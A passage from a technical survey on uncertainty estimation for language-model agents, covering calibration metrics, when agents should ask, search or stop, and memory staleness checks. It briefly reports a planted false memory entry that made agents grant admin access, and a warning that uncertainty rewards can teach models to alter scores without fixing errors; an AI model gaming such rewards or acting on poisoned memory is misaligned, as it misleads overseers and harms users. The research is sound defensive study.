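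Small test sets make many of these differences uncertain. AUROC compares successes with failures, so its precision depends heavily on how many runs had the rarer outcome. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, succeeded on only ten airline tasks. The 95% interval typically extended 0.10 either side of the estimate in combinations with at least 20 successes and 20 failures, and 0.17 in the other eight. With the wider interval, if the estimate is 0.65, the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.82. On airline tasks, the best rerun score beat the best self-assessment score for all five models, but the difference was clearly above zero only for Qwen3.5-9B (0.87 against 0.43).

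Three reruns make each task about four times as expensive. Using a model to check whether two runs had the same outcome adds only about $0.002 per task. The average AUROC of that score rose from 0.63 with one rerun to 0.68 with three, and it was still rising, so more reruns might help. A cheaper version kept the transcript of GPT-4o-mini's airline runs fixed and resampled only the next action at each turn. Its AUROC was at most 0.59, perhaps because small differences between actions matter only once the run continues.

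As with single answers, reruns can agree because the model repeats the same mistake. Across the τ²-bench tasks, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded, 40% where both failed and 22% where one succeeded and the other failed. If a model nearly always fails, its rare successes will mostly be compared with failures and look inconsistent, while its failures will agree with one another more often. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 11% of telecom tasks, and there the AUROC for agreement on outcomes fell to 0.34.

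### How confidence changes during a run

A warning that an agent is about to make a mistake, such as booking the wrong flight, needs to come before the run ends, so Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step to estimate the chance that the whole task would succeed. In their first test, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions by looking up articles, with a limit of six steps.

The agent's stated chance of success was on average 17 percentage points too low at step 1 and 32 points too high at step 6. About 66% of all runs succeeded, but only 13% of the 15 runs that reached step 6 did, so the average stated chance must have been about 49% at step 1 and 45% at step 6. The agent barely changed its estimate, although the runs still going were increasingly likely to fail.

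Pooling the steps hides much of this error, because underconfidence at one step can cancel overconfidence at another. Applying a single correction to the stated chances at all steps reduced the pooled calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028, but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged. Developers should therefore compare confidence with the success rate separately at each step.

Lin and colleagues also fitted a simple model that predicts success from the step number alone. They then repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions, and with Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in ALFWorld, the simulated household. In the table, a positive gap means the agent was overconfident. For ALFWorld, "early" and "late" mean the first and last ten of the 50 possible steps.

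| Test | Early gap (points) | Late gap (points) | AUROC, stated chance | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | −10 | +29 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +25 | +61 | – | 0.50 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | −12 | +42 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | +30 | +83 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

All four agents were overconfident late in their runs, and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened over time in each test. The late figure for Gemini is based on only 13 observations, because its runs averaged 2.7 steps. Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B (72% against 66%), but its pooled calibration error was about twice as large, at 0.248.

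How the stated chance compared with the step number depended on the model and the task. For Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, the step number was better calibrated, with an error of 0.046, and the stated chance ranked runs slightly better, but neither difference was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. For Gemini, the stated chance ranked runs clearly better but was far worse calibrated. In ALFWorld, the step number was better calibrated and ranked runs better for both models.

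Step number predicts failure well in ALFWorld because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue to the limit. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 16 steps with a 97% success rate on the easiest type of task, and 46 steps with a 14% success rate on the hardest. The pooled AUROC also gives extra weight to long runs, since each step counts as a separate observation. Llama succeeded in 32% of its runs, but those runs made up only 11% of the steps.

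However, the step number gives every run at step 20 the same score, so a developer can't use it to decide which of two runs at that step to stop. A useful confidence score should distinguish between them, and neither the pooled AUROC nor the calibration error directly measures whether a score does this.

Multiplying the agent's step confidences did better than the stated chance in ALFWorld, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.66 for Llama. The product isn't a valid probability of success when steps depend on one another. It also falls with almost every step, so it may have worked mainly because it reflects the number of steps in a run.

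An agent's confidence in a step and its confidence in the whole task can be wrong in opposite directions. When Qwen3.5-9B rated its individual ALFWorld actions, its confidence was 23 points too low early in the run and 31 points too low at the end. An action counted as right if it didn't move the agent further from the goal. Over the same steps, the model's confidence in the whole task went from too low to much too high. A correction fitted to one kind of confidence could therefore make the other less accurate.

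A fairly small number of labelled runs can correct the average level of confidence. On the HotpotQA data from Qwen2.5-32B, fitting a correction to 25 labelled runs gave better calibration than the raw stated chance in about three quarters of trials, and 200 runs did so almost every time. Adding more labels didn't improve the ranking. In ALFWorld, recalibrating Llama's forecasts gave almost every step the same score of about 11%, which reduced calibration error to nearly zero, but the resulting AUROC was 0.50.

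### How tools affect confidence

An agent's confidence also depends on which tools it uses. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence tools, such as web search, from verification tools, such as a program that runs the agent's code. Evidence tools may return irrelevant or wrong text, whereas verification tools return a definite result for a given input.

They tested Qwen2.5-3B in three ways: answering directly, using a tool because the prompt told it to, and using a tool after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. To avoid comparing easy questions with hard ones, they looked only at questions the model got wrong in all three settings. The table gives the model's average confidence in those wrong answers.

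| Tool | Test set | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Natural Questions | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Search | HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Python | AIME 2024 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Python | AIME 2025 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Python | MATH-500 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and Python made it less confident. The differences between no tool and trained tool use were statistically significant. Search still raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 16% to 43% after training, so removing it merely to improve calibration would lose that gain.

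Xuan and colleagues attribute the rise to noise in the retrieved text. This fits the earlier finding that a false passage can lower a model's measured uncertainty, but they didn't test the explanation by varying the quality of the documents. They also tested the two tools on different tasks. Confidence started at 0.97 on the mathematics questions, which left little room for it to rise, and lower on the factual questions. When the researchers merely prompted the model to use Python, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63% to 49%. Some of the drop in confidence may therefore have come from trouble writing code rather than useful checking.

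Even with Python, the trained model's confidence in its wrong answers averaged at least 87%. A flight agent that calculates a total fare with code might be less overconfident than one that reads the fare rules on a web page, but a developer would need to test either agent's stated confidence before relying on it.

Training can reduce the problem. Xuan and colleagues first considered a reward that gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence $q$. Under that rule, a right answer with zero confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with zero confidence. The model can therefore avoid any loss by giving up and admitting it. Their alternative keeps the two cases apart:

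$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A right answer now earns at least 1, and a wrong one earns at most 0. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much the stated confidence $q$ affects the reward. If they are equal, the model maximises its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right, so the best $q$ for an answer with a 70% chance of being right is 0.7. If $\beta_2$ is twice $\beta_1$, the reward penalises overconfidence more, and the best $q$ for the same answer drops to about 0.54.

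Training with calibration rewards reduced the calibration error of search agents built on three Qwen models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, by up to 68%. An alternative reward raised AUROC by up to 17% relative to the baseline while keeping accuracy competitive. The AUROC gain matters because simply rescaling confidence wouldn't change the ranking that AUROC measures. The models trained with a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and the improvement carried over to live web search.

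### Why some ALFWorld results are much higher

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* also tested verbalized confidence in ALFWorld and obtained far better results than Lin and colleagues did. It used 140 ALFWorld tasks and 140 from WebShop, a simulated online shop, with a limit of 50 steps. One agent simply alternated between reasoning and acting. The other also kept a record of its doubts and reconsidered actions when its confidence was low. The table gives AUROC for three ways of turning step confidences into a score for the run:

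| Agent and environment | Last step | Average | Lowest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, ALFWorld | 0.913 | 0.783 | 0.667 |
| Agent that reconsiders, ALFWorld | 0.968 | 0.905 | 0.791 |
| Plain agent, WebShop | 0.863 | 0.758 | 0.608 |
| Agent that reconsiders, WebShop | 0.888 | 0.782 | 0.755 |

The choice of step makes a large difference. For the plain ALFWorld agent, AUROC falls from 0.913 with the last step's score to 0.783 with the average score and 0.667 with the lowest. This is probably because the outcome is often visible by the last step. If the task is to put a clean apple in the fridge, a successful agent ends by putting it there, while a failing agent may still be looking for the apple at step 50. An agent can therefore judge its success accurately at the last step even if it could not have predicted it earlier.

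Measuring confidence at the end of a run helps less when the agent can't see the result. In τ²-bench's airline tasks, success depends partly on whether the final database exactly matches the correct one, and the agent never sees that comparison. When Bouchard and Chauhan asked for verbalized confidence after the final action in these tasks, its AUROC was only 0.40 to 0.70.

The timing doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because even the lowest-step score of 0.667 is above the 0.53 and 0.29 that Lin and colleagues found for forecasts over all steps. The tests also used different sets of ALFWorld games, and one asked for confidence in each action while the other asked for the chance of completing the task. Lin and colleagues used smaller models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* used larger ones such as GPT-5.1, and reports that stated confidence becomes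 less informative in small models, especially below 7 billion parameters. But a larger model doesn't guarantee good calibration, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident at every step on HotpotQA.

A high AUROC also didn't mean that the confidence scores were accurate as probabilities. The plain ALFWorld agent's last-step confidence had an AUROC of 0.913 but a calibration error of 0.31, and the reconsidering agent's had a calibration error of 0.17. A developer who wants to stop bad runs should measure both AUROC and calibration error at a fixed early point, such as step 10 or just before a payment, because a warning at step 50 comes too late for the agent to use.

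## When should an uncertain agent ask, look something up or stop?

A warning before the booking call helps only if the agent responds correctly, and the correct response depends on the cause of the doubt. If the request is ambiguous, the agent should ask the user, and if a fact is missing, it should search. If two sources disagree, more searching may not settle the disagreement, so Lin and colleagues recommend comparing the sources or passing the conflict to a person. If nothing available can reduce the risk, the agent can only accept it, stop, or hand the decision over.

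### The threshold rule

The oldest rule for acting on a confidence score is Chow's, published in 1970. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and $\lambda$ for declining to answer, where $\lambda$ is less than one half. The system should answer only if its chance of being right is at least $1-\lambda$. If the penalty for declining is 0.3, the threshold is 70%. The rule works only if the confidence score is calibrated.

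An agent usually has better options than declining. Suppose it has a 20% chance of making an error, and asking the user would remove that risk but carry a loss of 2. If the error would carry a loss of 1, such as booking a window seat instead of an aisle seat, the expected loss from going ahead is 0.2 and the agent should act. If the error would carry a loss of 50, such as booking a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city, the expected loss is 10 and the agent should ask.

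For an error with probability $p$ and cost $C$, a question that costs $c$ and removes the risk is worthwhile when $pC > c$, or $p > c/C$. For the ticket, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 4%. For the seat, the threshold is 200%, so asking is never worthwhile. An overconfident agent will ask too rarely under this rule. If it puts its chance of error at 3% when it is really 20%, it will buy the ticket without asking and lose 8 more on average than if it had asked.

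### The expected gain from intervening

The threshold rule assumes that the question removes the risk, which is often false. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend comparing outcomes directly. For an intervention $i$, such as asking, searching or stopping, the expected gain is

$$A_i(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{do}(i), h_t] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}, h_t]$$

where $h_t$ is the record of the run so far and $U$ is the value of the final result, after subtracting the cost of the intervention. The agent should intervene if the gain is positive, and choose the intervention with the largest gain.

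The table applies this formula to three bookings, each with a 20% chance of an error that costs 50. Asking the user costs 2, and checking the airline's website costs 0.5.

| Source of the risk | Gain from asking the user | Gain from reading the website |
|---|---|---|
| The user may mean the other Portland | +8 | −0.5 |
| The fare may not be refundable | −2 | +9.5 |
| Fog may delay the flight | −2 | −0.5 |

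The risk is the same in every row, so a threshold on risk would trigger the same response each time. In the last row, neither action helps, but the agent can still tell the user about the risk and let them decide whether the trip is worth it.

Two situations with equal risk can also differ in how easily the agent can undo a mistake. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which takes a moment to fix, with sending an email to the wrong person.

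The same logic applies to handing a case to a person, except that people make mistakes too. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 50 and using a travel adviser's time as a loss of 5. On a visa question, the agent is wrong 40% of the time and the adviser 35%, so the expected loss is 20 if the agent answers and 17.5 + 5 = 22.5 if the adviser does. On a fare question, the agent is wrong 20% of the time and the adviser 1%, so the expected losses are 10 and 0.5 + 5 = 5.5. The agent should hand over the fare question and keep the visa question, although it is less sure about the visa.

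The gain from an intervention is hard to estimate because the agent has to predict how the run would go both with and without it, but observes only one of these outcomes. Lin and colleagues note that researchers have no standard estimators or benchmarks for this, so most working systems use a threshold on some measure of uncertainty.

### Looking something up when confidence is low

Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2024), in *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent*, built an early system of this kind, called UALA. It works in stages:

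1. The model answers the question without tools.
2. If the uncertainty of the answer's tokens is below a threshold, the system accepts the answer.
3. Otherwise the agent searches Wikipedia or Google and answers again.
4. If the new answer is also too uncertain, the agent asks a person.

Han and colleagues had the model answer several hundred training questions and set the threshold at the 90th percentile of uncertainty among its correct answers. About one correct answer in ten will therefore trigger a needless search. The method doesn't limit how many wrong answers pass without a search, because it uses only correct answers to set the threshold.

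The table gives accuracy for GPT-3.5, with the total number of tool calls in brackets. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Test set | No tools | Tools on every question | UALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 34.8% | 32.0% (2,114) | 38.2% (403) |
| StrategyQA | 57.6% | 55.5% (709) | 65.5% (134) |
| MMLU | 69.0% | 55.8% (1,824) | 69.8% (662) |

The model did worse when it searched on every question than when it never searched. Some of the runs that always searched ended without an answer, but using the model's direct answer in those cases raised MMLU accuracy only to 59.8%. The search results therefore seem to have caused the model to get questions wrong that it would have answered correctly without them.

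UALA avoided most of that harm, but it isn't clear how much the searches contributed. A majority vote over nine answers, with no tools, reached 39.4% on HotpotQA and 70.0% on MMLU, slightly above UALA on both. With the open model LLaMA2-70B, UALA lowered MMLU accuracy from 64.7% to 56.7%, unless it fell back on the direct answer when a search failed.

Han and colleagues also tried verbalized confidence as the trigger for tool calls on HotpotQA. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 increased tool calls from 97 to 1,109 and reduced accuracy from 37.2% to 34.4%. The model's stated scores bunched near the top of the scale, so a small change in the threshold had a large effect.

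FLARE, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2023, decides whether to look something up at each sentence, while UALA decides once per question. The model drafts its next sentence, and if any token in the draft has a probability below a threshold, the system uses the draft to build a search query, retrieves documents and has the model write the sentence again. If the flight agent drafts "You can cancel free of charge within 24 hours" and gives "24" a probability of 0.3, below the threshold, the system looks up the cancellation rule before the user sees the sentence.

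This trigger has the same weaknesses as the minimum-probability score. It can start a search over a harmless choice between two wordings but miss a rule the model has confidently invented. Later methods are designed to improve on it. According to Lin and colleagues, DRAGIN (2024) combines token uncertainty with the model's attention to judge whether the text needs outside information at that point, and SeaKR (2025) bases its trigger on the model's internal states.

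A 2026 method by Jia and colleagues adds the option of declining to answer. It answers directly if the estimated risk of doing so is low, answers from retrieved documents if the estimated risk of that is low enough, and otherwise declines. It has to set the two risk thresholds together because only questions that are hard for the model reach the retrieval stage, and a threshold tuned on ordinary questions would be wrong for them.

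### When the sources disagree

A lookup may return a page that contradicts the model or another page. Suppose the airline's website gives 24 hours for free cancellation and a travel blog gives 48. A trigger that responds to missing knowledge doesn't suit this case, because the agent has conflicting information rather than too little.

Lin and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary uncertainty scores can fail to rise when the documents contradict the generated answer, which fits the earlier finding about false passages. The order of conflicting documents can also change the answer.

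Some 2026 methods therefore estimate conflict separately from missing knowledge. A developer without such a method can at least have the agent list each source's version of the rule before it answers. If the airline's page conflicts with a blog, the agent can prefer the airline's page. If two of the airline's pages conflict, the agent should tell the user, or check with the airline before paying.

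### Asking when several actions remain plausible

KnowNo, a robot-planning method by Ren and colleagues from 2023, replaces a hand-picked threshold with one that carries a statistical guarantee. It uses conformal prediction, a technique that outputs a set of answers large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. The planner gives each possible action $y$ a score $\hat f(y\mid x)$, and the method keeps every action that scores high enough:

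$$C(x) = \{\,y : \hat f(y\mid x) \ge 1-\hat q\,\}, \qquad \Pr\big(y^* \in C(x)\big) \ge 1-\epsilon$$

Here $y^*$ is the right action and $\epsilon$ is the error rate the developer will accept. If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out. If it contains several, the robot asks for help.

The developer calculates $\hat q$ from past cases where the right action is known. For each case, the developer computes 1 minus the score of the right action. With 99 cases and an accepted error rate of 10%, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest of these numbers. Suppose $\hat q$ is 0.8. The set then keeps every action with a score of at least 0.2. If the flight agent scores 12 May at 0.70 and 21 May at 0.25, both dates stay in the set and the agent asks. If the scores are 0.90 and 0.08, only 12 May stays in the set and the agent books it.

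The guarantee holds even if the planner's scores are poorly calibrated, but then the sets will be large and the agent will ask more often. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so a method with 90% coverage could include the right action 99% of the time for clear requests and 60% for confusing ones.

The guarantee weakens over several steps because it assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In an agent run, each step depends on earlier actions, so a wrong date at step 2 can take the agent into situations unlike any in the calibration data.

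Even if the guarantee holds at every step, the chances of error accumulate. Without knowing how the steps depend on each other, the developer can only add up their error rates, so ten steps at 5% each give a risk of up to 50%, and twenty steps give no guarantee. To keep the total for ten steps below 5%, the developer would need a rate of 0.5% per step. That requires at least 199 calibration cases and usually produces larger sets, so the agent would ask more questions. Lin and colleagues describe newer methods that build sets with joint coverage across all stages of a process, which avoids adding up the error rates.

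### Deciding whether a request is clear enough

A low confidence score may mean that the task is hard or that the request is vague, and only a vague request is a reason to ask the user for clarification. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the agent report the two separately. At each step, the model first rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 (one correct reading) to 1 (critical details missing), then chooses an action and states its confidence in that action. If the incompleteness rating is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask for clarification. The method needs only text output, so it works with models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

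To test it, Matsnev took tasks from WebShop, the simulated shop, and ALFWorld, the simulated household, and made half of them vague by deleting details such as a product's color or the object to be moved. When the agent asked about a vague task, it received the full instructions. The table gives the F1 score averaged over five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. F1 combines precision (of the runs in which the agent asked, the share with a vague task) and recall (the share of vague tasks on which the agent asked).

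| Method | F1, shopping | F1, household |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One confidence score, kept in the agent's record | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate score for the request | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Asking every time | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The separate score did much better than a single score, but the single-score results were low compared with the last row, which shows an agent that asks about every task. Because half the tasks were vague, that agent would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. On the shopping tasks, only GLM-4.7 beat that figure. F1 doesn't count the annoyance of needless questions, though, and some agents were selective. On the household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked about 48% of the vague requests, and when it asked, the request was vague 94% of the time.

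The best threshold varied by model. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek's F1 on household tasks from 0.72 to 0.88 but cut GPT-5.1's recall from 48% to 4%.

The extra self-assessment may also lower the agent's success rate. On REAL, a set of tasks on simulated websites, GPT-5.1 succeeded in 32.1% of runs with a single confidence score and 19.2% with the extra self-assessment. In runs that failed only with the extra self-assessment, Matsnev found that the agent had spent much of its reasoning debating whether the request was clear. Across all models and tasks, however, success fell only from 28.6% to 27.0%. Each model attempted each task once, so a drop that small could be chance.

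One way around this problem is to give the job to a different agent. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested coding agents on a version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with important details removed. One agent looked for missing information while another wrote the code. This system resolved 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent, and it asked fewer questions on simple problems. Some of the gain may come from the second agent's additional computation.

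### Choosing which question to ask

Once an agent decides to ask, it needs to pick the question that helps most. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) uses the definitions of the agent's tools to choose it. The definition of a booking function, for example, lists the arguments it needs and the values each one can take, so a program can calculate how much is still open. The paper's system, SAGE-Agent, assigns a certainty of 1 to an argument that the user has specified and $1/n$ to an open argument with $n$ possible values. It multiplies these to get the certainty of the complete call.

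Suppose the user wants to fly to Portland, which could mean either of two airports, and hasn't chosen between economy, premium and business class. Any complete call then has a certainty of 1/2 × 1/3, or about 17%. Asking about the airport would raise that to 33%, and asking about the class would raise it to 50%. The value of a question is the expected increase in certainty, so the airport question is worth 0.17 and the class question 0.33. The system subtracts a penalty for each time it has already asked about the same argument, and stops asking when the best remaining question is worth too little.

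In this example, the system asks about the class first, although flying to the wrong city is a much worse mistake. The formula treats all open values as equally likely and all errors as equally serious. Accounting for how serious each error is, as the expected gain from intervening does, would make the system ask about the airport first.

Suri and colleagues tested the system with a simulated user on requests about documents, cars, stocks, travel and files. The table gives the proportion of correct tool calls for GPT-4o, with the average number of questions in brackets. The middle agent had the tool definitions in its prompt but no formula for choosing questions.

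| Type of request | Basic agent | Agent with tool definitions | SAGE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 42.9% (2.68) | 55.7% (2.56) | 59.7% (1.39) |
| Explicit | 61.2% (2.15) | 68.1% (2.10) | 71.7% (1.08) |
| Impossible as stated | 58.9% (2.21) | 61.5% (2.03) | 67.3% (1.26) |

The formula roughly halved the number of questions and slightly improved the results. Most of the accuracy gain on ambiguous requests came from putting the tool definitions in the prompt. SAGE-Agent still asked roughly one question per explicit request, even though the user had already supplied everything it needed. With a penalty of 2 per question, these extra questions could cancel the benefit on routine bookings.

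### Training agents to act on uncertainty

*HiL Bench*, a test of how agents seek help, found three failure patterns: models can notice that they are unsure but carry on anyway, hold confident false beliefs with no sign of doubt, or make broad, imprecise requests for help. Better uncertainty scores would not fix the first failure, because the agent also has to learn to act on the scores it has.

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent when to use tools by making the reward depend on uncertainty. Lin and colleagues describe a method by Zhou and co-authors (2026) that rewards tool calls when the model is unsure and direct answers when it is confident. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents TRUST, a reward based on uncertainty, measured mainly by perplexity. TRUST improved tool use on three benchmarks and adds no computation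 after training. Because perplexity depends on wording, the reward may partly encourage predictable phrasing.

Suri and colleagues trained models with a reward based on their certainty formula. If the best tool call has a certainty of 0.9, calling the tool earns 90% of the usual reward and asking a question earns 10%. If the certainty is 0.17, the shares are 17% and 83%. They tested the trained models on When2Call, where the model must choose between calling a tool, asking, answering directly and admitting that it can't help:

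| Model | Before training | Ordinary reward | Reward weighted by certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 36.5% | 55.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 36.7% | 45.1% | 62.9% |

These results are from the best of three training runs, in tests where the model wrote its own response. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities the model gave to the four options, the weighted reward did slightly worse than the ordinary one for both models, at about 36% compared with 38%. Training changed what the models wrote much more than it changed those probabilities.

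Other rewards depend on the questions an agent asks. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* rewards questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, whereas a simpler reward might favor questions that merely sound polite. In *HiL Bench*, training a 32-billion-parameter model on a reward for good help-seeking improved both its questions and its success rate, and the gains carried over to other kinds of task. But Lin and colleagues warn that any reward that includes an uncertainty score can teach the model to change the score without fixing its errors. Developers should therefore also check a trained agent against real outcomes.

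### Stopping before a step that can't be undone

Stopping wastes a few minutes of the user's time if the flight agent has paid for nothing yet, but does much more harm if the agent has booked only half the trip. Waiting gives the agent more evidence about whether it needs help, but also brings it closer to a step it can't undo. Lin and colleagues conclude that a useful uncertainty score must rise early, while recovery is still possible.

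Questions are also most useful early. Oh and colleagues describe an ideal run in which early doubt prompts the agent to gather information, so that it settles the dates, budget and layovers before it books.

Agents can be trained to decide when to stop. A method by Pan and colleagues (2026), described by Lin and colleagues, rewards an agent for stopping a run that would have failed and penalizes it for stopping one that would have succeeded. This is close to training on the expected gain from intervening, but it requires an estimate of how the stopped run would have ended.

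A developer can also limit the damage without relying on a score, by having the system grant or withhold whole classes of actions according to their risk. Lin and colleagues call this capability gating. The flight agent could search and compare fares freely, but would need the user's approval for every payment. The user would have to answer one question per booking even when the agent is right, but would also catch confident mistakes that a threshold would miss, provided they read the dates before approving.

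## How can an agent check a plan against its memory?

An agent can check its plan for conflicts with its records before it asks the user to approve a payment. These records usually include the log of the current run, facts stored from earlier conversations, and notes on plans that succeeded or failed. The agent can compare the plan's assumptions with the stored facts, the plan's steps with known rules, and the whole plan with similar past cases.

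Suppose the user gives the flight agent a budget of $600, and the agent stores a plan to book a $520 flight to Lisbon. The next day, the user lowers the budget to $450. Before booking, the agent checks the plan:

| Part of the plan | Matching record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fly out on 12 May, back on 16 May | The user's message giving the dates | Agrees |
| Pay $520 | A budget of $450, which replaced $600 | Conflict |
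| Hold the seat, then pay | A rule that the user approves every payment | Missing step |
| Change planes in Madrid in 40 minutes | An earlier trip on which the user missed a 40-minute connection | Risk |

The agent should now look for a cheaper flight or ask whether the user would pay more. An agent that relied on token probabilities could easily miss the budget conflict, because the stored plan makes "$520" look certain.

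The check works only if the agent connects the flight's price with the budget. If the stored plan is just "book flight 2", it leaves out that the agent chose the flight to fit a $600 budget.

### Plans made from old information

*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) studies how teams of agents with a shared memory can follow outdated plans. One agent stores a plan, a requirement changes, and a later agent reads the new requirement but still follows the old plan. The same could happen to a single agent that returns to its own plan the next day.

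Giving the agent the latest budget doesn't help, because the agent already has it. The researchers therefore distinguish three versions of each input: the one the plan was based on ($F$), the acting agent's copy ($C$) and the current version held by the input's owner ($H$). An ordinary freshness check tests whether $C = H$, but detecting an outdated plan requires testing whether $F = H$. In the example, $C$ and $H$ are both $450, but $F$ is $600.

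Their system, PlanFence, makes this comparison before any action that the developer has chosen to protect, such as a payment:

1. When an agent stores a plan, the application attaches the IDs of the records that the agent used to make it.
2. Before the action, PlanFence follows these links back to the inputs that the developer has listed as relevant.
3. It requests the current version of each input from its owner.
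4. If all three versions match, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the agent makes a new plan from the current inputs, and PlanFence checks that one too.
5. If the new plan also fails, or a link is missing, PlanFence blocks the action.

The researchers first ran 30 reservation, order-fulfillment and deployment tasks without such a check. In 15 of them, the acting agent had the new requirement but took the wrong action from the old plan. In another 10, it had the requirement and acted correctly despite the old plan. The researchers defined this measure after looking at the runs, so the 50% failure rate is only a rough guide.

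They then tested which information a check needs. An existing validator detected none of 30 conflicts in inherited plans when it was given only what the acting agent had read, but detected all 30 when it was also given the versions each plan was based on. PlanFence, which finds those versions through the links, detected 29, and the remaining trial timed out at startup.

In a live test with five agents running Qwen3.5-35B, the requirement changed once after planning. Agents that fetched the new requirement only after choosing an action completed none of the 30 tasks because the information came too late. With PlanFence, they completed all 30. In a fairer comparison, the acting agent received the new requirement before it chose. It chose correctly in 28 tasks, but the team still completed none because another agent checked the result against the old requirement and undid the correct action.

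Over simulated mobile connections, PlanFence added a median of 143 to 237 milliseconds per action, regardless of how often the inputs changed. Announcing every change to every agent took 52 milliseconds per action when changes were rare and 1,196 when they were frequent, so it was faster than PlanFence only up to about one change per action. Making a new plan took about another 0.6 seconds.

PlanFence depends on the developer to list the relevant inputs, so it would miss the budget change if the developer left out the budget. It also doesn't check whether a plan is sensible. In a control test where nothing changed, two of the 30 decisions were wrong even though their inputs were current.

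### How errors get into memory

The budget check also fails if the stored budget is wrong. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* uses the term "memorization hallucinations" for cases where an agent assumes its memory is accurate without checking.

Some errors in an agent's memory begin as guesses that are stored as facts. Memory products such as Mem0 and LangMem use a language model to rewrite conversations as short facts, which can remove signs of doubt. If the user says, "I think my passport is valid until 2028," the product may store "Passport valid until 2028."

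In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested this with agents that decide who gets access to a computer system. Kwon planted a casual remark that Alice, who had only viewing rights, was now an administrator. Both products rewrote the remark as a plain fact in all ten trials, while a store that kept the original wording never did.

Kwon also put different wordings directly into the prompts of five models. With "Alice's clearance is admin", every model wrongly granted 81% of requests. With "Alice is probably an admin", the rates fell to between 0 and 40%, depending on the model. Naming a source for the confident claim usually made little difference. The exact percentages depend on the mix of requests Kwon wrote, but the effect of the wording is clear.

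This can happen without anyone planting false information. In another test, Alice's promotion was real, but she later lost the access, and that change was never added to the memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

A stored error can also prevent its own correction. In an example from *Belief Memory* (2026), an agent stores the conclusion that an API failed. It then avoids the API, so it never makes the successful call that would contradict the entry.

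Even after the user corrects a fact, the agent may retrieve the old version, because a question about the budget matches "The budget is $600" and "The budget is $450" roughly equally well. In *StaleBench* (2026), similarity search returned the outdated version of real facts 53% of the time. Finding the new version may not be enough. *STALE* (2026), which tested 400 scenarios, found that models could recognize a memory as outdated and still fail to act on the update.

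Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) built the *HaluMem* benchmark to locate these errors. It tests separately how well a memory system extracts facts from conversations, updates them and answers questions from them. It has about 15,000 labeled facts and 3,467 questions. The researchers found that errors accumulate during extraction and updating, then carry over into the answers.

Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, measure whether agents stop using old information. They simulated conversations with ten users over periods from a week to a quarter of a year. A good answer must include certain current facts and leave out certain outdated ones. If $P$ is the share of required facts included and $A$ the share of outdated facts left out, then

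$$\text{score} = \max\big(0,\; P - \lambda(1-A)\big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_{\text{outdated}}}{N_{\text{required}} + N_{\text{outdated}}}$$

where each $N$ is the number of facts of that type. For example, an answer that includes all three required facts but also uses the one outdated fact scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

All six memory systems did worse over a quarter than over a week on questions that asked agents to recall stored information. LangMem, for instance, fell from 71 to 39 points out of 100. The researchers examined 75 errors by hand. Outdated memories caused 16 of the 25 errors in recommendations, but incomplete retrieval caused 50 of the 75 overall. A plan check has the same weakness, since an agent that retrieves the dates but not the budget will miss any conflict with the budget.

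### Testing entries against the conversation

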